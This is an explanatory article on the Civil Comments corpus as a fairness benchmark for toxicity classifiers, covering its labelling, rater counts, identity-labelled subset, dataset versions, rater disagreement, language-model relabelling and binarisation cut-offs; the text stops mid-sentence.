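# The Civil Comments dataset as a fairness benchmark for toxicity classifiers, and its limits for identity-group analysis

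## Where the Civil Comments corpus came from and how it was labelled

Civil Comments is a public corpus of about two million reader comments from English-language news sites. Crowd workers, who do short rating tasks online, rated every comment for toxicity. For a little over a fifth of the comments, they also recorded which identity groups the text mentions, such as women, Muslims or gay people. Researchers use the corpus mainly to test toxicity classifiers, programs that score how toxic a text is likely to be. Civil Comments has become a widely used fairness benchmark because researchers can use the comments with both kinds of rating to check whether a classifier makes more mistakes on comments about one group than on comments about another.

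In this corpus, a toxic comment is one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. An identity mention is a rater's judgement that a comment refers to a group. A comment about Muslims counts as a mention of Muslims whoever wrote it, and the published data contain no user identifiers that could be used to work out the writer's background.

### The commenting platform and its archive

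The corpus is named after Civil Comments, a commercial plugin that news sites installed to run the discussions under their articles. Aja Bogdanoff and Christa Mrgan created the plugin, according to *Civil Comments*, a guide page from Coral, which also makes commenting software. The comments appeared on about 50 sites worldwide from 2015 to 2017, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project, which distributes the corpus.

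According to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication on the news business, the plugin had users rate comments for civility and say whether their own comment was civil before they could post it. Users answered two questions about each comment, which were meant to separate their opinion of its content from their opinion of its tone. Algorithms provisionally approved or rejected comments, but commenters made the final decision. The system alerted a site's staff when users repeatedly marked a comment as uncivil.

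People wrote these comments knowing that other readers would judge their tone, so the language is probably milder than on a forum without such a step, and findings from the corpus may not generalise to one. Some versions of the data also include a field that marks each comment as approved or rejected by the platform. These decisions are separate from the toxicity ratings, which came later. For example, the first comment in the training file calls an idea "so cool" and congratulates the people behind it. None of its four crowd raters called it toxic, but the platform's field marks it as rejected.

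Civil Comments shut down in December 2017, according to Coral. National Catholic Reporter, one of the client sites, had told its readers that the system had "worked better than any other system available to us" and would be unavailable after 1 December. When it closed, the company placed the public comments in an open archive on figshare, a repository for research data. According to TensorFlow, the archive contains the comment text, article and publication identifiers, timestamps, and the civility ratings that commenters had given. Anyone can reuse the text under CC0, a copyright waiver.

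At that point the archive had no toxicity ratings or identity information. Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet that works on online abuse and disinformation, added both.

### Why Jigsaw wanted real comments

Since 2017 Jigsaw had offered Perspective API, a free service that returned toxicity scores for texts sent by publishers and researchers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that in Jigsaw's early evaluations harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic purely because they named an identity. At its peak the service processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times had built it into their comment systems, so this fault could affect many people who were only describing themselves.

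The cause lay largely in the training data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to show how imbalances in such data lead to what they called unintended bias. Abusive comments often target particular groups, so the word "gay" appears in toxic comments more often than most words do. Because the word helps predict the labels, a classifier learns to associate it with toxicity and gives a high score even to a polite sentence containing it.

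Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) introduced the corpus in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They name three possible sources of such associations: the make-up of the online user pool, the labellers' biases, and the choice of which items to label. The last two apply to Civil Comments as much as to any other corpus.

Before 2019, Jigsaw measured identity-term bias with templates, which are short sentences with a gap that a program fills with one identity term after another. The set that Borkan and colleagues used had 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, and 50 identity terms. An advantage of templates is that the writer already knows whether each one is toxic, so no raters are needed, and if the score jumps when "gay" replaces "tall", the word must be responsible.

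Template sentences are short and simple, unlike much real writing, and they cover only the terms somebody thought to list. Borkan and colleagues point to phrases such as "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god", which refer to a group without using any of its usual nouns. A classifier could pass a template test and still mishandle an ordinary paragraph about a court ruling on marriage. When they ran both kinds of test on Perspective, scores were lower and varied more between groups on the real comments, although the same groups scored worst on both.

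Every metric in the 2019 paper assumes reliable toxicity labels. These are harder to guarantee for real comments, which need human judgement, than for templates, which are labelled by construction. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is significant and does not hold everywhere, so they kept the template set alongside the new corpus.

### The 2019 release

Jigsaw released the data through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. In the competition, *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, which opened in April 2019, entrants were asked to build a model that recognises toxicity while keeping bias around identity mentions low. Hartmann and colleagues, otherwise severe critics of Perspective, note that few commercial providers publish their own failures and then run public competitions on them.

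The corpus grew in stages, which explains some of the conflicting sizes in later descriptions. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, which quotes Jigsaw's engineers, reports roughly 250,000 identity-labelled comments in the first release. Borkan and colleagues give 450,000. Another release later in 2019 added the individual answers of almost 9,000 raters, whereas the competition files contain only totals for each comment.

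In 2019, Borkan and colleagues first used the corpus to test two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier, the original and one that Jigsaw had retrained to reduce bias. Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody can rerun the test on the service it was designed for, though the corpus will still be available.

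### What the raters had to answer

A rater saw one comment at a time. If the comment was a reply, the rater did not see the comment it replied to. The main task was to rate the toxicity of the comment by choosing one of four answers:

- Very toxic
- Toxic
- Hard to say
- Not toxic

The instructions to raters followed the guidelines that Jigsaw had published for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues observe that these guidelines let a rater call a comment toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone, while the public definition requires both.

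Raters then answered questions about kinds of toxicity. The released files contain six of these subtypes: severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit content. Identity attack is the subtype that most often causes confusion in fairness studies. It is a form of toxicity in which a comment attacks someone because of an identity, whereas an identity mention is neutral. For example, a report that a mosque has opened mentions Muslims but attacks nobody. Borkan and colleagues left the subtypes out of their analysis.

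The identity questions were separate, and raters answered them for only part of the corpus. The 2019 paper gives two examples, "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and the same question about race and ethnicity. For each, raters ticked every option that applied from a fixed list.

| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | male, female, transgender, other gender |
| Sexual orientation | heterosexual; homosexual, gay or lesbian; bisexual; other sexual orientation |
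| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other religion |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, White, Asian, Latino, other race or ethnicity |
| Disability | physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, other disability |

That makes 24 options, but the table in the 2019 paper lists only 23 because it omits Asian. This is almost certainly a slip, because the same paper reports results for Asian and the released files have a column for it, as the field list in Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* confirms. A study that copies its list of groups from the 2019 table will leave out a group for which data exist.

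Borkan and colleagues do not present the list of identities as complete. They chose it to balance the range of identities against how accurately raters could recognise them and the expected number of examples of each. Nationality, age and social class are absent, so these labels cannot be used to test how a classifier treats comments about immigrants from a particular country or about old people. Several options are also catch-alls. "Other religion" groups Sikhs with followers of every other unlisted faith, so an average over the group describes none of its members well.

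### From answers to rater fractions

The competition files do not contain the answers one by one. They contain, for each comment and each label, a rater fraction: the share of the comment's raters who gave it that label. For toxicity the calculation is

*f = k / n*

where *n* is the number of people who rated the comment for toxicity and *k* is the number who answered either "toxic" or "very toxic". The identity fractions work the same way. If three of the four people who answered the identity questions ticked "female", the comment's value for female is 0.75. A comment can have high values for several identities at once.

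Dividing *k* by *n* loses some information about the raters' answers. A comment whose four raters answered "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic" has a toxicity fraction of 0.5. So does a comment with two answers of "toxic" and two of "not toxic", or one with two of "very toxic" and two of "hard to say". A "hard to say" answer counts in *n* but not in *k*, so it affects the fraction in the same way as "not toxic". The separate fraction for severe toxicity recovers some of the lost information.

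VentureBeat reports that Jigsaw meant these numbers to be used as probabilities: if 7 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, a model trained on such data might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. On that reading, the fraction is an estimate of how a larger population of raters would divide, and its accuracy depends on the number of raters, *n*.

### How many raters saw each comment

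Published descriptions differ on how many people labelled each comment. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) gives "up to 10 annotators" for each comment, and more than ten for some. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) gives ten for every comment, and more than a hundred for some. Jigsaw, quoted by VentureBeat, said that each comment had 3 to 10 raters, and that a few had up to thousands because of sampling and methods for improving accuracy.

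The released files include the number of toxicity raters for each comment. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) counted them for the 1.25 million comments in the training file that belong to a usable reply thread. The median was four, and 66% of the comments had exactly four raters. Heavily rated comments are uncommon. One of Yue's checks, which required replies with at least 20 raters, used 38,985 replies, about 4% of those in the study. Ten raters is therefore near the top of the ordinary range, and a description that gives ten as the standard number makes the labels look much more reliable than they are.

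Suppose that 30% of all possible raters would find a certain comment toxic, and that raters answer independently. The chance that none of four raters would flag it is 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24%. With ten raters, the chance is 3%. A toxicity fraction of zero in this corpus usually means that four people saw nothing wrong with the comment, but a sizeable minority of readers could still take offence. With four raters, the fraction can also take only five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

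Yue's count covers 69% of the training file and does not separate out the comments with identity labels, so the typical number of raters could differ somewhat in the comments used for a fairness test. The files also give the number of identity raters in a separate column, so a study can report both medians for its test set with a few lines of code.

### The identity-labelled subset

Annotators were never asked the identity questions about most comments. Borkan and colleagues describe a corpus of 1.8 million comments, 450,000 of them with identity labels, which is probably the source of the common statement that a quarter of the corpus has them. The share in the files is slightly lower, at 22.4%. TensorFlow lists 405,130 identity-labelled comments for training, 21,293 for validation and 21,577 for testing, a total of 448,000. The whole corpus, including both of its evaluation files, has 1,999,514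 comments. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a later study from the team behind Perspective, also gives 22%.

The identity fields are empty for the other 1.55 million comments. The first comment in the training file, for example, had four toxicity raters but no identity raters, so it has no value for any of the 24 identities. An empty field means that no one labelled the comment for identity, and the comment may well mention a group.

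Jigsaw picked some of the 448,000 comments with models it had trained on earlier rounds of identity labelling, so they are not a random sample. It did this so that raters would see identity content often, because comments that mention a particular religion or a disability are rare. The 2019 paper does not report how many comments Jigsaw picked this way.

The subset with identity labels therefore cannot show how often people mention a group. In the training file, 53,429 comments count as mentioning women, about 13% of those with identity labels. That percentage reflects how the comments were selected as well as what people wrote, so it is not the share of all news comments that mention women.

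The model used to find some of the comments was trained on earlier labels, so it probably selected comments that name a group outright more often than those that refer to one obliquely. If classifiers behave differently on oblique references, the subset will understate the difference. The size of this effect is unknown because the files do not mark which comments the model selected. Two classifiers can still be compared on the same test comments, provided the conclusion is limited to those comments. It is much harder to justify using a group's error rate in this subset as an estimate for live traffic on a news site.

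### Counts and toxicity rates in 2019

Borkan and colleagues published the following figures for a selection of identities. The last column multiplies the first two.

| Comments | Count | Toxic | Toxic comments (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,804,875 | 8.00% | about 144,400 |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.03% | 6,686 |
| Female | 53,429 | 13.68% | 7,309 |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.29% | 532 |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.77% | 294 |
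| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.38% | 3,121 |

These rates reproduce the imbalance that caused the problem with Perspective. A comment that mentions gay people is about three and a half times as likely to be labelled toxic as a comment from the corpus as a whole. If a classifier's only input were whether a comment mentions gay people, its best estimates of the chance of toxicity would be 28% for comments that do and roughly 8% for the rest. It would give the higher score to all 7,876 comments in the homosexual group that raters did not find toxic, which are the comments a test for unfair flagging examines. Training on Civil Comments does not by itself remove unintended bias from a classifier, and may well introduce it.

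High rates of toxic comments are not confined to minorities. The heterosexual group has a higher rate than the transgender group, perhaps because people seldom mention that someone is heterosexual except when arguing about sexual orientation. Raters marked which groups a comment mentions, not which groups it attacks, so a toxic comment in the heterosexual group may attack gay people.

The first row is an imperfect point of comparison because it covers the whole training file, while the other rows come from the partly preselected subset. Most of the file has no identity labels, so the first row includes an unknown number of comments that mention men, women or gay people but aren't labelled as doing so. The 8.00% describes the corpus overall well, since *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* gives 7.99% for all two million comments and Yue found 7.6% in reply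 threads. It does not describe comments that mention no identity. The rows also overlap, because a comment about a husband and wife can count under both male and female, and every figure depends on the cut-off used to turn a fraction into a yes or a no.

Some identity groups have few toxic comments even in the training file. The heterosexual group has 294. The two evaluation files are each about one eighteenth the size of the training file, so at the same rate each would contain around 16.

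### Versions in circulation

"Civil Comments" can refer to several different files, some of which cannot be used for analysis by identity group.

| Version | Comments | Identity columns |
|---|---|---|
| Original archive on figshare | about 2 million | none |
| Kaggle competition files | 1,804,874 training; 97,320 in each of two test files | 24, filled for the identity-labelled subset |
| TensorFlow, default | 1,804,874 / 97,320 / 97,320 | none |
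| TensorFlow, identities | 405,130 / 21,293 / 21,577 | 24 |
| TensorFlow, covert offensiveness | 48,074 training; 2,455 test | 24 |
| TensorFlow, toxic spans | 7,939 / 682 / 2,000 | none |
| TensorFlow, in context | 9,969 | none |
| Hugging Face, Civil Comments | 1,804,874 / 97,320 / 97,320 | none |
| WILDS version | identity-labelled subset only | eight merged identities |

*Rows with three numbers give training, validation and test comments in that order.*

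The Kaggle files are the most complete. Besides the labels, they contain both rater counts, the platform's decision to approve or reject each comment, and readers' reactions, such as likes. The test file that entrants received during the contest had no labels. Jigsaw later published the two labelled test files with names ending in "expanded".

The versions that newcomers are most likely to load, TensorFlow's default set and Hugging Face's *Civil Comments*, have labels for toxicity and its six subtypes but not for identity. A fairness study based on either must identify groups another way, such as by searching the text for identity words, so its results concern a different set of comments from those labelled for identity. Adding the identity labels to the Hugging Face version takes some work because it has no comment identifiers. Yue joined it to the Kaggle files by discarding duplicates and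 then comparing comments' exact text and toxicity fraction. This matched 98.5% of the non-toxic comments in the study.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face data unlike their training data, includes the identity-labelled subset with fixed splits. It keeps the toxicity subtypes as extra information but omits the roughly 1.5 million comments without identity labels. The paper suggests that researchers could still train on the omitted comments by first inferring each comment's group.

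The smaller sets serve special purposes. For the covert set, raters looked for offence hidden in sarcasm, humour or coded language. TensorFlow describes this set as about 20% of the identities set's training and test splits, although the listed sizes come to about 12%. Since June 2022 the catalogue has also carried a warning about a data quality issue in the covert set. The toxic-spans set marks which characters in a comment raters found toxic. The in-context set has new toxicity ratings from people who could see the preceding comment. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* describes another offshoot, the Specialized Rater Pools Dataset of 2022, in which an LGBTQ group, an African-American group and a general US group each gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments.

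Authors sometimes write only "the Jigsaw dataset", which is ambiguous because Jigsaw has run two other Kaggle competitions besides the Civil Comments one. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists an earlier contest with about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and a later multilingual one that reuses the data from the first two. Of the three, the page describes only the Civil Comments data as having annotations for identity mentions.

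## What an identity label does and does not tell you

A fairness study on Civil Comments usually reports one figure for each identity, such as an error rate for comments labelled "Muslim" and another for comments labelled "Christian". An identity label records only that crowd workers thought a comment referred to the group, so these figures don't measure how the classifier treats Muslims or Christians themselves. The label doesn't indicate whom the comment attacks, who wrote it, or whether members of the group would judge it as the raters did.

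### Mention, target, author and judge

These four things can differ even in ordinary comments. The examples below are invented, and the second column lists the identities raters would probably tick.

| Comment | Mentions | Attacks | Evidence about the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White people who still defend segregation are idiots." | White | defenders of segregation | none |
| "As a gay man, I found the bishop's letter moving." | homosexual, male, Christian | nobody | says he is gay |
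| "We all know which lot did this. Send them home." | possibly none | a group that readers of the article could name | none |
| "They been knew that bridge was unsafe." | none | nobody | grammar typical of African American English |

The first comment is an insult, so raters would probably call it toxic, and it would count as a toxic comment in the White group. A classifier that misses it gets a worse score for detecting toxicity in that group. Someone reading the score might conclude that the classifier fails to protect white people, although the insult it missed was aimed at racists.

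The identity attack label does not solve this problem, because the files do not record which identity a comment attacks. If a comment mentions both Muslims and Christians and has a high value for identity attack, a researcher has to read it to find out which group it attacks. The third comment, by contrast, attacks a group without naming it, so it may not count towards any group.

The dataset does not record which identity groups a comment's author belongs to. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 12% of harmless comments that mention Muslims and 5% of harmless comments that mention Christians. This is good evidence that it hampers discussion of Muslims, some of which will be by Muslims. It does not establish that Muslim writers are flagged more often than Christian writers, since nobody knows how many of the comments mentioning either group were written by its members. *Is Your Toxicity My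 Toxicity?*, the 2022 study in which separate groups of raters judged the same comments again, uses identity mentions as a proxy for discussion both within a community and about it, and acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart.

The difference between who a comment mentions and who wrote it matters most for speakers of a dialect. Earlier research, which the 2022 study summarises, found that Perspective was more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English than to other comments. But a comment written in that dialect about a bus timetable mentions no identity, so it isn't included in the Black group. Most comments in that group may be in standard English. A classifier could therefore perform equally well on comments that mention Black people and comments that mention white people, and still flag one dialect far more than another. Testing for this requires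 data about the writer or the dialect.

Some comments in dialect may also have lost ratings if the original raters had a box for comments they could not understand. The form in the 2022 study had such a box and gave "different dialect" as one possible reason. That form follows instructions Jigsaw had published earlier.

### What changed when other people judged the comments

The toxicity labels also depend on who gave them. Jigsaw did not choose the original raters by identity, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that it never documented the demographics of Perspective's raters. The 2022 study tested whether raters' identities affect their labels. A recruitment company assembled three pools of English-speaking raters aged 18 to 35 in the United States. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of 50 screening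 questions correctly.

The 25,500 comments came from Civil Comments. The researchers sampled a third for mentions of African Americans, a third for mentions of LGBTQ people, and a third without regard to either. To limit the raters' exposure to abuse, they drew only 30% of the sample from comments that Perspective scored above 0.6. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which produced 382,500 sets of answers.

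The researchers then compared the odds that each pool would apply a label. In the table below, a value under 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label than the other pool.

| Label | Control relative to LGBTQ pool (95% interval) | Control relative to African American pool (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 (0.939 to 0.976) | 0.986 (0.968 to 1.004) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 (0.886 to 0.925) | 0.942 (0.923 to 0.962) |
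| Insult | 0.930 (0.912 to 0.948) | 1.066 (1.046 to 1.086) |
| Profanity | 0.957 (0.932 to 0.982) | 0.954 (0.930 to 0.978) |
| Threat | 0.820 (0.784 to 0.858) | 0.714 (0.684 to 0.745) |

For toxicity, the label that fairness studies use, these differences are very small. If the control pool called 10% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 would mean that the LGBTQ pool called 10.4% toxic. The difference between the control and African American pools was not statistically significant. The intervals are narrow because there were so many ratings, but only hundreds of people provided them, so a difference this small could reflect the habits of the particular people recruited.

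Small average differences can hide large disagreements that cancel out. The average scores of the LGBTQ and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.5% of comments, and those of the African American and control pools differed that much for 12.4%. The disagreements went in both directions about equally often. Among these comments, the control pool rated more of them toxic than the African American pool did (7.2% against 4.5%) and more than the LGBTQ pool did (6.6% against 5.3%).

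Three comments were among those the pools disagreed about most. One complained that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called it toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another mocked the habit of calling a white gunman "mentally ill" instead of a terrorist. All the control raters called that one toxic, and none of the African American raters did. The third, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", was toxic according to four of the five control raters but none of the LGBTQ raters. Under the control pool's labels, a classifier that correctly didn't flag this comment would be scored as wrong.

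The frequency of such cases is harder to estimate. If individual ratings of a contested comment have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two random groups of five people will differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. The rate would be much lower for uncontested comments, but there was only one control pool, so it is unclear how much of the 12% is due to chance. Comments that mention an identity made up 71% of the large disagreements and about 49% of the comments with no disagreement. This could be because belonging to a group changes how people read comments about it, or because comments that mention an identity divide raters of every kind.

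A further test gives stronger evidence that the choice of raters matters. The researchers trained a separate model on each pool's labels and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one. The control model scored higher than the LGBTQ model on the original Civil Comments labels (0.903 to 0.869) but lower on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech classifiers (0.746 to 0.792). So the LGBTQ model looks weaker only when it is judged against the labels of ordinary crowd raters.

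### In-group and out-group judgements on other text

Research on other texts has found larger disagreements. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of comments, and even those who agreed that a comment was toxic disagreed about what kind of toxicity it was. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues tested more directly whether members of a group see comments about their group differently from outsiders. They took posts about eight groups from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated text about minorities. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group, on a scale from 1 to 5.

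Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outsiders called posts toxic more often overall. Outsiders tended to see harm that members did not see in posts about women, Jewish people, LGBTQ people and Black people. In posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that members saw. Disagreements were more evenly split for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

The 27.5% figure does not apply directly to Civil Comments, because it comes from machine-written posts, most with an invented conversation around them, and the raters answered a different question. Some disagreement is also inevitable with three people on each side. If members' views are the standard, outsiders erred in different directions for different groups, and this is the finding that matters for a fairness test. Civil Comments does not record which raters belonged to the group in question, so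 researchers cannot check for the same pattern there.

### Relabelling the corpus with language models

When people disagree, a language model might cheaply provide more consistent labels. Yue tested this in October 2026 on the 1.25 million comments from reply threads, using the same four possible answers that the raters had. The test used the crowd majority as its standard, so a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, as they did for 7.6% of the comments.

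| Labeller | Comments flagged | Toxic comments flagged | Non-toxic comments flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | 92.2% | 54.1% | 0.10 |
| One crowd rater | 10.0% | 59.5% | 6.5% | 0.43 |

*Sonnet labelled a sample of 60,668 comments. The single rater is compared with the majority of the comment's other raters.*

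Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. All three models agreed with the crowd less than a randomly chosen rater did. Haiku flagged three times as many comments as the crowd majority but missed a third of the comments the majority found toxic.

Many of the extra flags occurred because the models tended to treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that did not contain "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

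Yue's evidence is mostly against the possibility that the models noticed real rudeness that the crowd missed. The pattern was just as strong among comments in which no rater had found toxicity of any kind. In those comments, Haiku's rate of flagging rose from 8.3% to 42.9% with the number of second-person words. Changing only the pronouns in harmless replies deep in a thread lowered the rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic slightly increased the distortion this pattern caused.

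Yue's main subject is whether toxicity rises as a thread gets deeper, but the mathematics applies to identity groups too. Let *D* be the difference between two groups in the share of comments that the crowd finds toxic. If a new labeller flags the same share *t* of toxic comments and the same share *f* of non-toxic comments in both groups, then the difference it reports is

*D′ = (t − f) × D*

Errors of this kind shrink the difference without reversing it, as long as *t* is larger than *f*. In the training file, 28.4% of comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mention women, a difference of 14.7 points. With Haiku's overall rates, the difference would shrink to 0.463 × 14.7, or 6.8 points. Only error rates that differ between the groups can create a false difference or reverse a real one. If harmless comments about one group contain "you" more often,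 perhaps because people argue about that group more, Haiku's labels would make comments about that group look more toxic than the crowd's labels do.

### "Or" and "and" in the definition of toxicity

Disagreement between labellers is harder to interpret if they were not judging the same thing. Hartmann and colleagues observe that the public definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, while the raters' guidelines required only one of the two.

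The form from the 2022 rater-pool study supports them. It let raters call a comment toxic if they found it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to drive someone out of a discussion. The word "otherwise" could imply that rudeness counts because it drives people away, but a rater in a hurry would probably read the sentence as a list of separate reasons. Yue's prompt for the language models, which the paper presents as using the raters' definitions, has "that is" where this form has "or otherwise". The prompt may therefore have set a stricter test than the form did, which would make the models' higher rate of flagging more striking.

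The difference could affect some groups more than others. An invented example is the comment "Two men beat my brother for holding his boyfriend's hand, and the officer laughed." It is not rude, but it is upsetting enough that some readers might leave the discussion. A rater could call it toxic under the "or" reading but not under the "and" reading. Because reports of abuse naturally mention the group that suffered it, the "or" reading may add toxic labels to comments about the groups that people abuse most. This effect is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

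Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity drives people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them. The same comment may repel some readers and attract others, so a rater who predicts whether people will leave has to decide which people to consider.

### How label errors create or hide a fairness gap

A common fairness test compares false positive rates, meaning the share of non-toxic comments that a classifier wrongly flags. The test treats the raters' labels as correct, so errors in those labels change the result. In an invented example, three groups each have 1,000 comments, of which 200 are actually toxic. The classifier flags 160 of those 200 in each group.

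| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really non-toxic comments | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **True false positive rate** | **5.0%** | **5.0%** | **10.0%** |
| Raters' errors | none | 50 toxic comments labelled non-toxic | 40 non-toxic comments labelled toxic |
| Comments labelled non-toxic | 800 | 850 | 760 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| **Measured false positive rate** | **5.0%** | **9.4%** | **5.3%** |

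The raters missed 50 hostile comments in group B, perhaps because only members of the group would recognise the insults. The classifier correctly flagged 40 of them, but the test counts all 40 as mistakes. The classifier therefore appears biased against group B, although it treats groups A and B identically.

The classifier is biased in group C, where it wrongly flags twice as many harmless comments. But the raters also wrongly labelled 40 of those comments toxic, so the bias almost disappears from the results. This is a realistic danger when a classifier has learned from the same kind of raters who labelled the test set. Hartmann and colleagues similarly argue, about Perspective, that when a benchmark's labels come from the same rating scheme as the model's training data, high agreement shows only that the model follows the scheme.

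Even if raters make errors at the same rate in every group, those errors can create a gap in measured false positive rates when the groups have different shares of toxic comments. Suppose raters label a quarter of toxic comments as non-toxic in every group, and the classifier again flags 80% of toxic and 5% of non-toxic comments. In a group with 14% toxic comments, about the rate for comments that mention women, the measured false positive rate is 7.9%. In a group with 28%, about the rate for comments that mention gay people, it is 11.6%, although the true rate is 5% in both groups.

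### How far more raters and synthetic tests help

Borkan and colleagues had two answers to the problem of unreliable labels: many ratings for each comment, and the template test.

Collecting more ratings makes a label depend less on who happened to see the comment, which matters when most comments had about four raters, but it doesn't correct errors that most raters share. If only 30% of raters recognise a remark as an insult to Muslims, asking a hundred people instead of four makes a wrong majority label more likely. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that weighting raters by expertise or background might improve accuracy, but left this to future work.

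The template test is the better reply because it does not use raters' labels, so mistaken crowd labels in the test set cannot explain its results. When Borkan and colleagues tested the original version of Perspective on templates, it ranked a toxic sentence without the word "homosexual" above a harmless sentence containing it only 43% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For bias this crude, agreement between the template test and the real comments is strong evidence that the classifier is at fault.

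Tests with template sentences also showed that the choice of raters can affect a classifier's bias. In the 2022 study, the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels mistook harmless sentences containing "queer", "homosexual" or "muslim" for toxic ones less often than the control model did. The model trained on the African American pool's labels did better than the control on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer".

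However, simple template sentences can't show how to label the comments that raters disagree about. They are written to have obvious labels, while many real comments, such as sarcasm about how newspapers describe white gunmen, have no obvious label. When a gap appears only in the real comments, the template test can't show whether the classifier or the labels caused it.

### Old news comments, read on their own

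Raters also judged replies without seeing the comments they answered. Xenos and colleagues later had new raters judge some of these replies with the preceding comment visible. Of the 9,903 re-rated replies that Yue analysed, the original raters had called 7.2% toxic and the new raters called 1.2% toxic. Context may not explain all of this sixfold drop, because the two sets of raters were different people.

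Context can make comments look more toxic as well as less. *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* found that people judged more social media texts toxic when they had contextual information. In ModelCitizens, adding an invented conversation tended to change labels from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to harmless for posts about the other groups. The missing thread adds noise, and if news comments follow the same pattern, it could also change the order in which groups appear in a fairness table.

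The results are also limited because all the comments are in English and come from news sites, where people mostly discuss public events. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. An English corpus would not reveal a failure like that. Results may not transfer even to another English dataset.

The comments also date from 2015 to 2017, and the corpus has stayed the same since. Slurs and coded language change, which Hartmann and colleagues accept as a good reason for Jigsaw to have kept retraining Perspective. A classifier released in 2026 may handle every insult from 2016 correctly but miss newer ones, and it may wrongly flag words that a group has since reclaimed.

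## Turning rater fractions into yes-or-no labels

Most fairness metrics require a yes or a no: either a comment mentions a group or it doesn't. The files give only rater fractions, so researchers binarise them with a cut-off. A comment with rater fraction *a* for an identity counts as a mention when

*a ≥ t*

where *t* is the cut-off. The toxicity fraction goes through the same step, so two cut-offs decide where each comment lands in a fairness table.

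### Why 0.5 became usual, and what happens to ties

The Kaggle competition set the precedent for a cut-off of 0.5. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, anyone can rebuild the competition's yes-or-no toxicity labels by marking a comment as toxic when its published fraction is at least 0.5. This cut-off is naturally read as a majority vote, which is how *WILDS* describes its labels for both toxicity and identity, while noting that one could binarise them differently. *Striving for data-model efficiency* (Rolf, Packer and colleagues, 2022) requires an average of at least 0.5 for identity labels and uses a similar rule for toxicity.

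The phrase "majority vote" doesn't specify whether a study required a fraction of at least 0.5 or more than 0.5. If five of ten raters tick "Muslim", the comment passes the first test and fails the second, although five is not a majority. One script hosted by the Community Data Science Collective has a misleadingly named function, "gt.0.5", which looks short for "greater than 0.5" but tests for at least 0.5.

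Ties are common when few people rate a comment. If raters in general would split evenly over a comment, ten of them tie 25% of the time and four of them tie 38% of the time. Three or five raters can't tie, so a threshold of "at least 0.5" is stricter for some comments than for others. It requires two of three raters to tick the label, two of four, or three of five. By Yue's count, four is the usual number of raters for toxicity.

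### How often a real mention fails the test

Suppose a comment refers to a group indirectly, and 60% of all possible raters would tick the identity. With unlimited raters its fraction would be 0.6 and it would pass. With ten independent raters, the chance that at least five tick it is

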